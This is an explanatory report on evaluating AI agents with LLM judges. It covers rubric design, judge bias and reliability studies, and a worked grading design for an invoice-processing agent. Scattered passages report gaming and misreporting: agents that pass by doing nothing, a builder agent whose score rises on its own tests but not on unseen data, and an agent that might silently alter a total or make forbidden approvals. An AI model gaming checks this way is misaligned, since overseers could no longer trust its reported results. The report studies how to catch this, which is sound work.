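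*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near agreement. In the version used here, a difference of one point on the three-point scale counts a ninth as much as a difference of three. Its values therefore can't be compared directly with SLR-Eval's kappa of 0.74 for yes-or-no verdicts. Any two of the three judge models gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of checkpoints, although their rankings were similar. The study used only one expert, so it can't show how closely two experts would have agreed.

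Wang and colleagues had carried out the attacks themselves, so they knew which files they had changed and which settings had let them in. Security experts turned this knowledge into checkpoints, each with a stated source of evidence. The judge could check whether the agent's report mentioned a particular malicious file without having to investigate the computer. A company that grades reports on real attacks would not have such a complete answer key.

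### What the judge needs to know

In both studies, the rubric contained most of the knowledge that the judge needed. Other criteria require information from outside the rubric, as these constructed examples show:

| Criterion | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| The report gives the size of the market in 2025 | The report |
| The cited page supports that figure | The report and the cited page |
| The report's total for the company's sales is correct | A verified reference answer, or the data and a program to add it up |
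| The agent read each file before editing it | The full trace |
| The code uses the product's current login method | The code and up-to-date product documentation |

A judge that lacks this information may guess. Microsoft warns of this problem when one model writes code and another judges it. If the first model lacks information about how a product works, the second probably does too, and a criterion such as "uses the SDK correctly" (the SDK is the product's toolkit for programmers) lets it approve broken code. Microsoft doesn't measure how often this happens. It recommends spelling out correct use in the criterion, and also building and running the code, since code can look right and still fail.

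A model that lacks information about a company's private technology would write plausible checks for the wrong behaviour, and code based on the same misunderstanding would pass them. For such technology, a person therefore almost always has to write the criteria or correct a model's draft.

Microsoft also argues that a small model with explicit criteria can match a leading model with vague ones. RuVerBench did not test this comparison, but its results suggest that explicit criteria are not always enough. Given the same well-defined criteria as the best judge, the small Qwen3.5-9B scored within seven points of it on research reports but almost 18 points below it on coding traces. Explicit criteria can provide knowledge the judge lacks, but the judge still has to find the evidence in a long trace.

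Some checks are better done in code than by a judge model. A Microsoft team wanted to check whether generated projects used recent versions of the company's software. A small judge model could find the version number but could not reliably compare it with the latest one, however the team worded the criterion. The judge also calculated total scores that looked plausible but were wrong. Each problem led to a week of bad data. The team wrote a program to compare the versions, left the judge to find the number, and stopped asking it for totals.

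A reference answer is helpful only if it is independent of the system being graded. In *Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 40 requests to analyse text in spreadsheets, many of which have no single correct answer. They used an LLM judge, and took a separate run of their own system as the reference. They acknowledge that the results measure agreement with that run, not absolute quality. Their system matched the reference well on the order of items partly because it is consistent from run to run, so a mistake it made in every run would count as agreement.

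Microsoft recommends testing a judge before relying on it, using five to ten real outputs that a person has already graded, and rewording the criteria until the judge grades them all correctly. Real outputs matter because agents do things that test writers don't expect, such as splitting one file into three. The test needs repeating whenever the criteria, the judge model or the software around it changes.

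Five to ten outputs are enough to expose a badly worded criterion, but not to estimate how often the judge is wrong. A judge that errs on one output in five has a 33% chance of getting five out of five right, and an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten. Rewording the criteria until every verdict is correct makes a perfect result even less informative, because the new wording may fit only those examples. For a fairer estimate, a team can set aside more graded outputs and test the judge on them only after it finishes editing the criteria.

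## How 21 judge models compare on agreement, consistency and bias

A team with a clear rubric still has to choose a judge model. Suppose a judge compares two answers and always picks the first. It gives the same verdict every time, so it has perfect *reliability*. But it has no *validity*, because its verdict depends on the order of the answers, not their quality. If the better answer is equally likely to come first or second, this judge is right half the time.

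Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judge models from nine providers, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026 on three sets of paired answers:

| Benchmark | Pairs | What the judge should match |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | Experts' preferences between chatbot answers, including ties |
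| JudgeBench | 350 | Which answer is objectively correct, in subjects such as maths and coding |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | Which answer people chose and which they rejected |

Every judge gave one verdict on each pair. On the first two benchmarks, 17 of the judges also repeated their verdicts three to five times, with the answers in both orders. A separate test on MT-Bench measured whether each judge favoured longer answers or answers in a particular position. The researchers suppressed the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so those models might do better in normal use.

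RewardBench's standard loading program puts the better answer first in every pair, so an invalid judge that always picks the first answer would score 100%. Kappa would not separate this judge from a good one, because it is zero for every judge when the correct label never varies. Norman and colleagues therefore shuffled the order of the answers.

### Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, at only 0.51, even though it agreed with the experts on 84.9% of pairs. Across the 21 models, percentage agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

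Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) are equally common, chance agreement is about one third. Agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333), or 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. Kappa includes those pairs, and a judge that always names a winner gets all of them wrong. An evaluator who compares the two figures should first check that they cover the same items.

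The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a model several places. The JudgeBench kappas are more spread out, ranging from 0.27 to 0.88.

The narrow range on MT-Bench can also hide progress. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical kappas there (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46), but their kappas on JudgeBench were 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61. A team that needs a judge to check an agent's calculations will therefore learn little from a ranking based on human preferences between chatbot answers.

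### Position and length

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it changed its choice in 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the two answers swapped places.

Norman and colleagues measure *position bias* as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer. An unbiased judge scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. Qwen scored 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, with a reliability of 0.988. These two were exceptions among the eight judges with a reliability above 0.95. The other six had a position bias below 0.06.

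Qwen changes its choice in 18.9% of pairs, so its position bias should be at most 0.095 if every verdict names a winner, but the reported bias is 0.192. Ties or differences between the runs may have inflated that figure, so the share of changed choices is easier to interpret.

MiniMax M2.7 changed its choice in 18.1% of pairs, almost as often as Qwen, but its position bias was only 0.020. It was also the least consistent judge, so many of its changes were probably random. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority would remove some of MiniMax's errors but few of Qwen's. An evaluator can detect Qwen's errors only by showing each pair in both orders and treating a changed choice as no clear preference.

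Harder questions made most judges more sensitive to the order of the answers. The median share of choices that changed when the order was swapped rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from just under 4% to about 2%.

*Length bias* is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. They contrast this with figures of 20 to 40% from 2023, but those are shares of variance, not correlations, so the comparison does not show how far length bias has fallen. The new result also comes from a single prompt. A judge asked whether a report is "thorough" might still reward padding. An evaluator can test this by adding sentences that contain no new information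 and grading the report again.

### From choosing between answers to grading one

Most of the judges described so far grade one output at a time, so they can't favour an answer because it comes first or second. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) avoided position bias this way when testing judges for a dental hygiene coach. The order in which a prompt lists the possible verdicts may still matter, so *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shuffled that list.

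The difference between reliability and validity applies to grading single outputs as well as comparing pairs. A judge that passes every output is the equivalent of one that always picks the first answer in a pair. Im's customer-service judge came close to this, since its verdicts were stable but it missed most failures. Detecting such a judge requires testing it on outputs known to be wrong, because swapping the order of answers cannot reveal the problem.

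The warning about rankings probably carries over too, since different models did best on RuVerBench's research reports than on its coding traces. The figures for position and length bias don't carry over, because Norman and colleagues measured them only on pairwise comparisons.

### Whether judges favour their own work

A judge with *self-preference* grades its own output higher than equally good work by another model. This is hard to measure because it is hard to establish that two outputs are equally good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own outputs an average score of 4.88 and other models' outputs 3.79. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored their own work significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored theirs significantly lower.

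These gaps may reflect quality, because a model that writes better answers should give itself higher scores. The apparent self-preference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for other explanations. Judges did show bias when labels identified an output as their own or another model's, so evaluators should remove such labels before grading.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It defines self-preference as the probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer, minus the probability that it favours a similarly inferior answer from another model. Suppose a judge wrongly prefers its own incorrect answer on 30% of hard questions and a comparable model's incorrect answer on 28%. Only two percentage points are then self-preference, and the other 28 reflect the difficulty of the questions.

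DeShong and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured models from their own family. They compared how far apart each judge rated two small models with how far apart a control judge rated them. None of the five judges met their criterion for bias, but they compared only two models and had no expert grades, so they could have missed a small bias.

Other researchers do find favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured their own family when grading with rubrics, and another study in which judges favoured models that behave like them. Choosing a judge from a different family is therefore a sensible precaution where it is easy to do, but it does not protect against errors that models from different families share.

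### Nine judges worth about two votes

Many evaluators use several judges and take a majority vote, expecting the others to correct one judge's errors. This works well if the judges err on different items. If three judges that are each right 80% of the time all err on the same items, the majority is also right 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. The calculation uses the average correlation between the errors of two judges, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. For *k* judges, the number of effective votes is

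k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges in the study had an average φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, so no vote among them could correct those errors. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the wrong verdicts on these items came from choosing "contradiction" too readily, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

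Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 judges in all. In one of their experiments, five judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two graders:

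| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much as people agreed with each other. On task quality, which covers requirements that a grader can verify, the figure was 88%. Averaging several judges' scores brought the result closer to the judges' consensus, not to the human scores.

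People did not agree strongly with each other either, so a single person's score is a noisy target. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore compare judges with one person at a time. Comparing them with the average of three people would have raised the correlation on task quality from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. Judges could then have looked better than people only because an average is easier to match than one person's score.

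Panels can still help on some tasks. On RuVerBench, leading models made mostly different mistakes, perhaps because its criteria were narrow and the researchers had removed ambiguous ones. To find out whether a panel will help, an evaluator needs human labels for a sample of outputs, including some on which all the judges agree.

### Cheaper judges with the same errors

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether judges with a different design make different mistakes. They compared three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two *decision models* (TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts, applying rubric criteria to single outputs, including chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies.

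Decision models were much cheaper than LLM judges. Jev graded everything in 29 seconds for about six cents, while Gemini took 16 minutes and cost about $20, or 325 times as much. Each decision model's accuracy was compared with that of three LLM judges on nine sets of outputs, for 27 comparisons. Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four, while the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. Most of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't show that the models were equally accurate.

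Judges with similar accuracy sometimes all did poorly. On one set of chatbot replies, Jev and all three LLM judges matched the human label less often than a baseline that ignored the reply and always predicted the same score. The baseline matched the human label 60.0% of the time.

The decision models' errors were also similar to those of the LLM judges. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's most confident wrong verdicts with the LLM judges' verdicts on the same cases. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. High-confidence errors are the most likely to be shared, so these figures do not describe all mistakes, but they are also the errors that a confidence score will not flag.

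This limits what a team can gain from a *cascade*, in which a cheap model grades everything and passes uncertain cases to an LLM judge. A cascade improves accuracy only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. Even with confidence thresholds optimized using the correct labels, no cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. More expensive LLM judges did not change this, and the main benefit of a cascade was lower cost.

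Some of the shared errors may come from faults in the rubric. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and every LLM judge gave lower average scores than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that people may have followed conventions that the rubric did not state, such as how much to deduct for a minor mistake. Adding those conventions to the rubric might correct errors that adding more judges would not.

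### Choosing between safety research proposals

Judges struggle most when even experts find it hard to say what makes one piece of work better than another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

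At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers held discussions and kept only the preferences they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

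Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, at 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were only 92 pairs. The best of 19 models guessing independently would also score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning and reached 58% when it scored each proposal separately.

Changing the order of the proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders. Averaging did not correct a second bias. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models focused on how well they answered it, even though the rubric told graders not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points,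 but there were only 18 pairs.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might score higher with more time, so the results do not show how well either could judge proposals under better conditions.

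A model that is strong on other tasks can still judge poorly. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, which could be bad luck with only 92 pairs. The model could also consistently favor something the researchers do not, in which case rerunning it would produce the same wrong preference.

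## A worked design for an agent that processes invoices

The agent in this example is invented, and the numbers are illustrative unless attributed to a named study. The agent reads an invoice, finds the matching purchase order and delivery record, compares the three documents, and either posts a payment or places a hold. Accountants call this comparison a *three-way match*.

Each trial produces three things to grade: a JSON record of the invoice's values and the page each came from, the agent's changes to the payment database, and, if the agent places a hold, a reason code with a short explanation. The test set is 200 past invoices for which an accountant has recorded the correct values and decision. The company also wants to monitor the agent on live invoices, for which it has no reference answers.

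In one invoice, a supplier called Harrow Pumps bills the company for 40 valves at $50 each and 10 pumps at $300 each. That comes to $5,000, and 20% tax adds $1,000, for a total of $6,000.

### Twelve failure modes and their graders

The schema suggests some of the failure modes, and reading traces reveals others. In the table, a *blocking* failure should stop the company from releasing a new version of the agent, and a *tolerable* failure is one that staff can correct at little cost.

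| Failure mode | Severity | Grader | Evidence the grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing, or a record that a program cannot read | Blocking | Code | Record and schema |
| Extracts a wrong value | Blocking | Code | Reference values |
| Drops, repeats or invents an invoice line | Blocking | Code | Reference lines, after alignment |
| Cites the wrong page | Tolerable | Code | Text of each page |
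| Pays an unknown supplier or the wrong bank account | Blocking | Code | Supplier register |
| Matches the wrong purchase order | Blocking | Code | Reference order number |
| Pays for more than the company ordered or received | Blocking | Code | Purchase order and delivery record |
| Pays an invoice twice | Blocking | Code | All payments before and after the trial |
| Changes an unrelated record | Blocking | Code | Database before and after, and a log of changes |
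| Holds an invoice that it should have paid | Tolerable | Code | Reference decision |
| Pays despite a dispute that justifies a hold | Blocking | Judge | Dispute note, invoice and hold policy |
| Explains a hold too vaguely for staff to act on | Tolerable | Judge | Explanation and all three documents |

The evaluator writes a code check when a rule can decide the result from data the grader has. If the data is missing, the evaluator should try to supply it before turning to an LLM judge, which would need it too. A judge is the right choice when the data is available but needs interpretation.

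Sometimes no grader can see the evidence, for example if staff approve payments by phone. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) has a coding agent write graders and instructs it to declare such a requirement unchecked instead of inventing a criterion for it. This rule also suits human evaluators.

Whether a check needs an LLM judge can depend on the data. For the 200 test invoices, the accountant has already decided whether each dispute note justifies a hold, so a program can compare the agent's action with that decision. Live invoices have no such decision to compare against, so the company needs a judge for them. The agent's explanations need a judge on both test and live invoices because the agent writes a new one each time.

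*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly in a test with 60 supplier invoices. Code checks whether the agent flagged the right invoices and named the right type of discrepancy, which accounts for 80% of the score. An LLM judge assesses whether the stated reason is specific enough for a reviewer to act on, which accounts for the other 20%.

### Checks that need no reference answer

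On live invoices, a program can still look for contradictions within the agent's record and between that record and the company's data:

- *Lines and total:* 40 × $50 + 10 × $300 = $5,000.
- *Tax:* 20% of $5,000 is $1,000, and the two add up to $6,000.
- *Dates:* the order date is no later than the invoice date, which is no later than the due date.
- *Supplier:* the register lists Harrow Pumps as approved, and the payment goes to the bank account listed there.
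- *Source:* each value appears on the page that the agent cited.
- *Payments:* the total paid against the invoice does not exceed $6,000.

Evaluators can take much of the arithmetic from published standards. Peppol, a network for exchanging electronic invoices, classes violations of its arithmetic rules as "fatal". Its rule *BR-CO-14* requires the total VAT (value-added tax) to equal the sum of the VAT amounts for each tax category. *BR-CO-15* requires the total with VAT to equal the total without VAT plus the VAT. Under *BR-CO-16*, the amount due is the total with VAT, minus anything already paid, plus a rounding amount.

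These details prevent false fails. A rule that the lines plus tax must equal the amount due would reject a correct record if Harrow had already received a $500 deposit. Delivery charges cause the same problem. Under the Norwegian procurement rules on anskaffelser.dev, the total before tax includes charges as well as the line amounts.

The supplier can also make a mistake. If Harrow prints a total of $6,100 instead of $6,000, an accurate record fails the arithmetic check. The agent should copy $6,100 and hold the invoice, so the check should pass if the figures add up or if the agent held the invoice for an arithmetic error. An agent that silently changed the total to $6,000 would pass the arithmetic check but fail the source check, because $6,000 does not appear on the page.

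The payment check limits the total paid, not the number of payments, because the company may pay in instalments. It also has to recognise "INV-1042" and "1042" as the same invoice. The program can remove prefixes and punctuation before comparing invoice numbers, and flag any two payments with the same supplier, date and amount but different invoice numbers for a person to review.

### A wrong order number that passes all six checks

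Suppose the company orders the same valves and pumps from Harrow every month. The May invoice has "Order 4502" at the top and "Previous order: 4471" below. The agent records 4471, the April order, which Harrow has delivered but not yet billed.

The lines, tax and dates are consistent. Harrow is an approved supplier, the number 4471 appears on the cited page, and nobody has paid this invoice before. Even the three-way match succeeds, because both orders are for the same goods at the same price. The mistake is discovered when the April invoice arrives and the agent holds it because order 4471 already has a payment.

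Comparing the order number with a reference value exposes this error on the test invoices. For live invoices, the company could add a rule that the number must appear next to the word "Order" at the top of the page, but the rule would fail on other layouts. An accountant who checks a random sample of live invoices is more likely to find errors that no rule covers.

Reference answers can also be wrong if they follow an outdated rule. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an agent handles a $45,000 invoice that matches its purchase order and comes from an approved supplier. The written procedure requires no further review, but the current policy requires the procurement department to review anything over $25,000. An accountant who used the old procedure to prepare the reference answers would also have missed the required review. The supplier's record had a field marking procurement review as required,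 so checking that field would have caught the error.

### Testing the graders

Before grading the agent, the evaluator should test the graders on outputs whose correct verdict is known, because people tend to blame the agent when a grader is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a software benchmark, 24 of which caused correct work to be rejected. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

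The tests need an empty output, *seeded errors* (mistakes the evaluator inserts on purpose), and correct variants, which the graders should pass.

| Test output | Correct verdict | Fault it could reveal in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice lines in a different order | Pass | Compares lines by position |
| Amount due reduced by a deposit | Pass | Ignores earlier payments |
| Two instalments that add up to $6,000 | Pass | Treats the second as a duplicate |
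| 4 valves instead of 40 | Fail | Does not multiply quantity by price |
| Order 4471 instead of 4502 | Fail | Does not compare order numbers |
| Correct payment, plus a change to another supplier's bank account | Fail | Checks only the payment |
| Empty output on an invoice that needs a hold | Fail | Accepts the absence of a payment as a hold |

The last test is meant to prevent an agent that does nothing from passing, as it could on many tasks in the original *τ-bench*. The grader therefore has to check for a hold with a reason code.

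To find gaps in such a set, the Veritas team removed one check from the grader and looked for changes in its verdicts on the test outputs. If removing the bank-account check leaves every verdict the same, the set contains no error that only this check can catch. The evaluator should then add a test output in which the agent pays the wrong account.

The code checks in *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that edit office documents, caught 174 of 180 seeded errors. A person also reviewed 128 verdicts on real submissions and found three false passes and three false fails. This review matters because seeded errors may not resemble the errors agents make, as *GameEngineBench* (2026) points out. Whenever someone finds a real mistake by the invoice agent, the evaluator should add it to the set of seeded errors.

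A grader that only compares the database before and after a trial can also miss changes that the agent later reverses. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents that trade digital ownership tokens, compared this kind of grader with one that reads the whole trace. Both accepted all 366 correct variants. Of 3,184 recorded trials, the before-and-after grader passed 23 that the whole-trace grader failed. Some of these contained forbidden approvals, and in others the agent carried out only part of a request that should have been all or nothing. The invoice agent could change a supplier's bank details, pay the new account and then restore the old details, so its grader also needs the log of changes.

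Double payments need their own tests because they may be rare in ordinary trials. One likely cause is a payment request that times out, leaving the agent unsure whether the payment went through. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 12 tasks that created this uncertainty. When the reply was unclear and the change had not taken effect, the models completed only 14 of 180 trials, compared with 70 of 180 when replies were clear. After 235 of the 310 unclear replies, the models neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried.

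The evaluator can test the agent on 40 invoices where the payment request times out, 20 where the payment went through and 20 where it did not. An agent that always retries will pay the first 20 invoices twice, and one that never retries will leave the other 20 unpaid. An agent that checks whether the payment went through before deciding to retry can get all 40 right.

### Validating the judge for dispute notes

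The judge for live invoices decides whether a note justifies a hold under the company's policy. The answer is yes for "Two valves arrived cracked, replacements on the way" and no for "Two boxes dented, valves fine". The judge receives the note, the invoice and the policy, but not the agent's decision or reasoning, which might bias its answer. A program then flags every invoice that the agent paid even though the judge answered yes.

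hamel.dev recommends a separate judge for each failure mode and 100 to 200 expert labels to validate each one. The accountant therefore labels 200 paid invoices with dispute notes, half of which the agent should have held. The evaluator divides them into three sets:

| Set | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | Examples that may appear in the judge's prompt |
| Development | 80 | Finding disagreements and improving the prompt |
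| Test | 80 | One final measurement |

Nobody should use the test examples to make changes. If the judge does poorly on them and the evaluator revises the prompt again, the next final measurement needs new examples.

*AppSci-Bench* shows that a score can be misleading when it is measured on the same examples that guided the changes. In its main experiment, models build agents and write their own tests, with a median of 7.5 examples. In the one revision analysed for the invoice task, the builder's score on its own test rose by 54.9 percentage points, but the score on unseen invoices did not change.

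If 10% of paid invoices with notes were paid wrongly, the accountant would have to read about 1,000 at random to find 100 failures. The evaluator can instead search for likely failures or create them by editing existing notes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each seeded fault with a nearly identical control that lacks it. A judge that flags both versions has not detected the fault, and flagging the control raises its false-alarm rate. The study also counts a missing verdict on either version as an error, so a judge cannot improve its score by skipping hard cases.

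Edited notes may be easier to judge than real ones, which would make the catch rate look too high. The test set should therefore use real notes where possible, with edited ones mainly in the other two sets.

### Correcting the judge's figure

Suppose the judge flags 24 of the 40 failures in the test set (a catch rate of 60%) and 2 of the 40 correct payments (a false-alarm rate of 5%). The company then runs it on 1,000 live invoices that have dispute notes and that the agent paid. The judge flags 105 of them, or 10.5%.

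Let *p* be the true failure rate, *q* the flagged share, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Flags come from two groups. Failures make up a share *p* of the invoices, and the judge flags a share *c* of them. Correct payments make up 1 − *p*, and the judge flags a share *f* of those. The total is

q = pc + (1 − p)f = f + p(c − f)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − f) / (c − f) = (0.105 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.10

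At the estimated failure rate of 10%, about 100 of the 1,000 invoices are failures. The judge flags 60 of them, along with 45 of the 900 correct payments.

The flagged share is close to the true rate here only because the 45 false alarms nearly cancel out the 40 missed failures. If an improved agent reduced the true failure rate to 2%, the flagged share would fall only from 10.5% to 6.1%, and the company would greatly underestimate the improvement.

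This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of correct answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the version used here, which applies to failure rates.

### The uncertainty from 80 labels

The 10% is much less certain than it looks, because the evaluator measured *c* and *f* on only 40 invoices each. Two false alarms in 40 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate between about 1% and 17%. If the true rate were 10.5%, false alarms alone could explain every flag, and the agent might have made no mistakes.

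Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance that includes the uncertainty in all three measurements. Written for failure rates, with *n* live invoices, *m₁* labelled failures and *m₀* labelled correct payments, it is

Var(p) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + p²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (c − f)²

With *n* = 1,000 and *m₁* = *m₀* = 40, the standard error is 6.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is 10% ± 11.9 points, or 0% to about 22% after cutting off negative values. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the interval is 0% to about 20%.

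The false-alarm term accounts for 86% of the variance inside the brackets, so labelling more correct payments would narrow the interval, but grading more live invoices would hardly help. With 400 labelled correct payments instead of 40, and the same measured rates, the interval narrows to about 4% to 16%. Correct payments are also easier to find than incorrect ones.

For a judge this weak, the company would do better to estimate the failure rate without it. If the accountant labelled 80 *random* live invoices and found 8 failures, the interval would be about 10% ± 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues also found that human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected judge for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers, though the corrected judge was more precise on an easier benchmark. For the invoice agent, a judge with a 90% catch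 rate and a 2% false-alarm rate would reduce the margin to about 5 points with the same 80 labels.

A weak judge may still be useful for finding individual errors. In this example, more than half of the invoices it flags are real failures, compared with one in ten of all invoices.

### When the correction breaks down

The formula gives a negative rate when the flagged share is below the measured false-alarm rate. If the judge flagged 3% of live invoices, the estimate would be −3.6%. The true rate may then be close to zero, or the measured false-alarm rate may be wrong, which is likely when the label set is very small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

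The formula also becomes unstable as the catch rate approaches the false-alarm rate, because it divides by the difference between them. If the two are equal, the judge is equally likely to flag a failure or a correct payment, so its flags contain no information about the failure rate.

A less obvious problem arises when the judge's *c* and *f* differ between the labelled invoices and the live ones. The failure rate can differ without harm, which is why the test set can be half failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review items to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human-written items, so the correction relied on the assumption that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs.

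Comparing two versions of an agent is especially risky. Suppose a new version pays more invoices with long, ambiguous notes, and the judge's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%. If the true failure rate stays at 10%, the judge flags 13.2%. With the old false-alarm rate, the formula gives an estimated failure rate of 14.9%, so the new version looks much worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When the estimates for both models were corrected with the same set of error rates, Gemma came out 21.8 or 33.0 points behind, depending on the judge, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

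Measuring the error rates separately for each version avoids this bias but requires more labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labels for each of two conditions, and its corrected difference could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

Fiedler got the most dependable results with *PPI++*, which starts from expert labels on a random sample of each model's outputs and uses the judge to adjust the result:

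p = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share overall − flagged share in the sample)

Suppose the accountant finds 12 failures in 100 random invoices, and the judge flags 13 of the same 100 but only 10.5% of all invoices. The sample probably contains slightly too many failures. The method sets λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. Here λ would be about 0.5, which lowers the estimate from 12% to about 10.7%. If the judge is useless, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies on the expert labels alone. PPI++ also failed in some of Fiedler's biology comparisons, where it got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size.

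### Reporting the results

For the 200 test invoices, the report could list results by failure mode:

| Failure mode | Severity | Invoices with this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or invoice line | Blocking | 9 |
| Wrong purchase order | Blocking | 6 |
| Payment despite a justified dispute | Blocking | 4 |
| Double payment | Blocking | 0 |
| Wrong page cited | Tolerable | 14 |
| Unnecessary hold | Tolerable | 9 |
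| Vague explanation (flagged by the judge) | Tolerable | 12 |

An invoice can have several failures, so the rows add up to more than the number of faulty invoices. Here, 16 invoices have a blocking failure, 30 have a tolerable one and 6 have both. The agent passes all blocking checks on 92% of invoices and all tolerable checks on 85%. Its *pass-all rate*, the share of invoices that pass every check, is 80%.

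hamel.dev recommends pass-all rates, separated by severity if necessary, and advises against complicated weighted scores. With 12 equally weighted checks, an otherwise perfect trial that ends in a double payment would score 92%. *AppSci-Bench* uses a weighted average for its invoice task, and 30% of the score is the share of problem invoices that the agent flagged. An agent that flagged every invoice would get full marks on that part.

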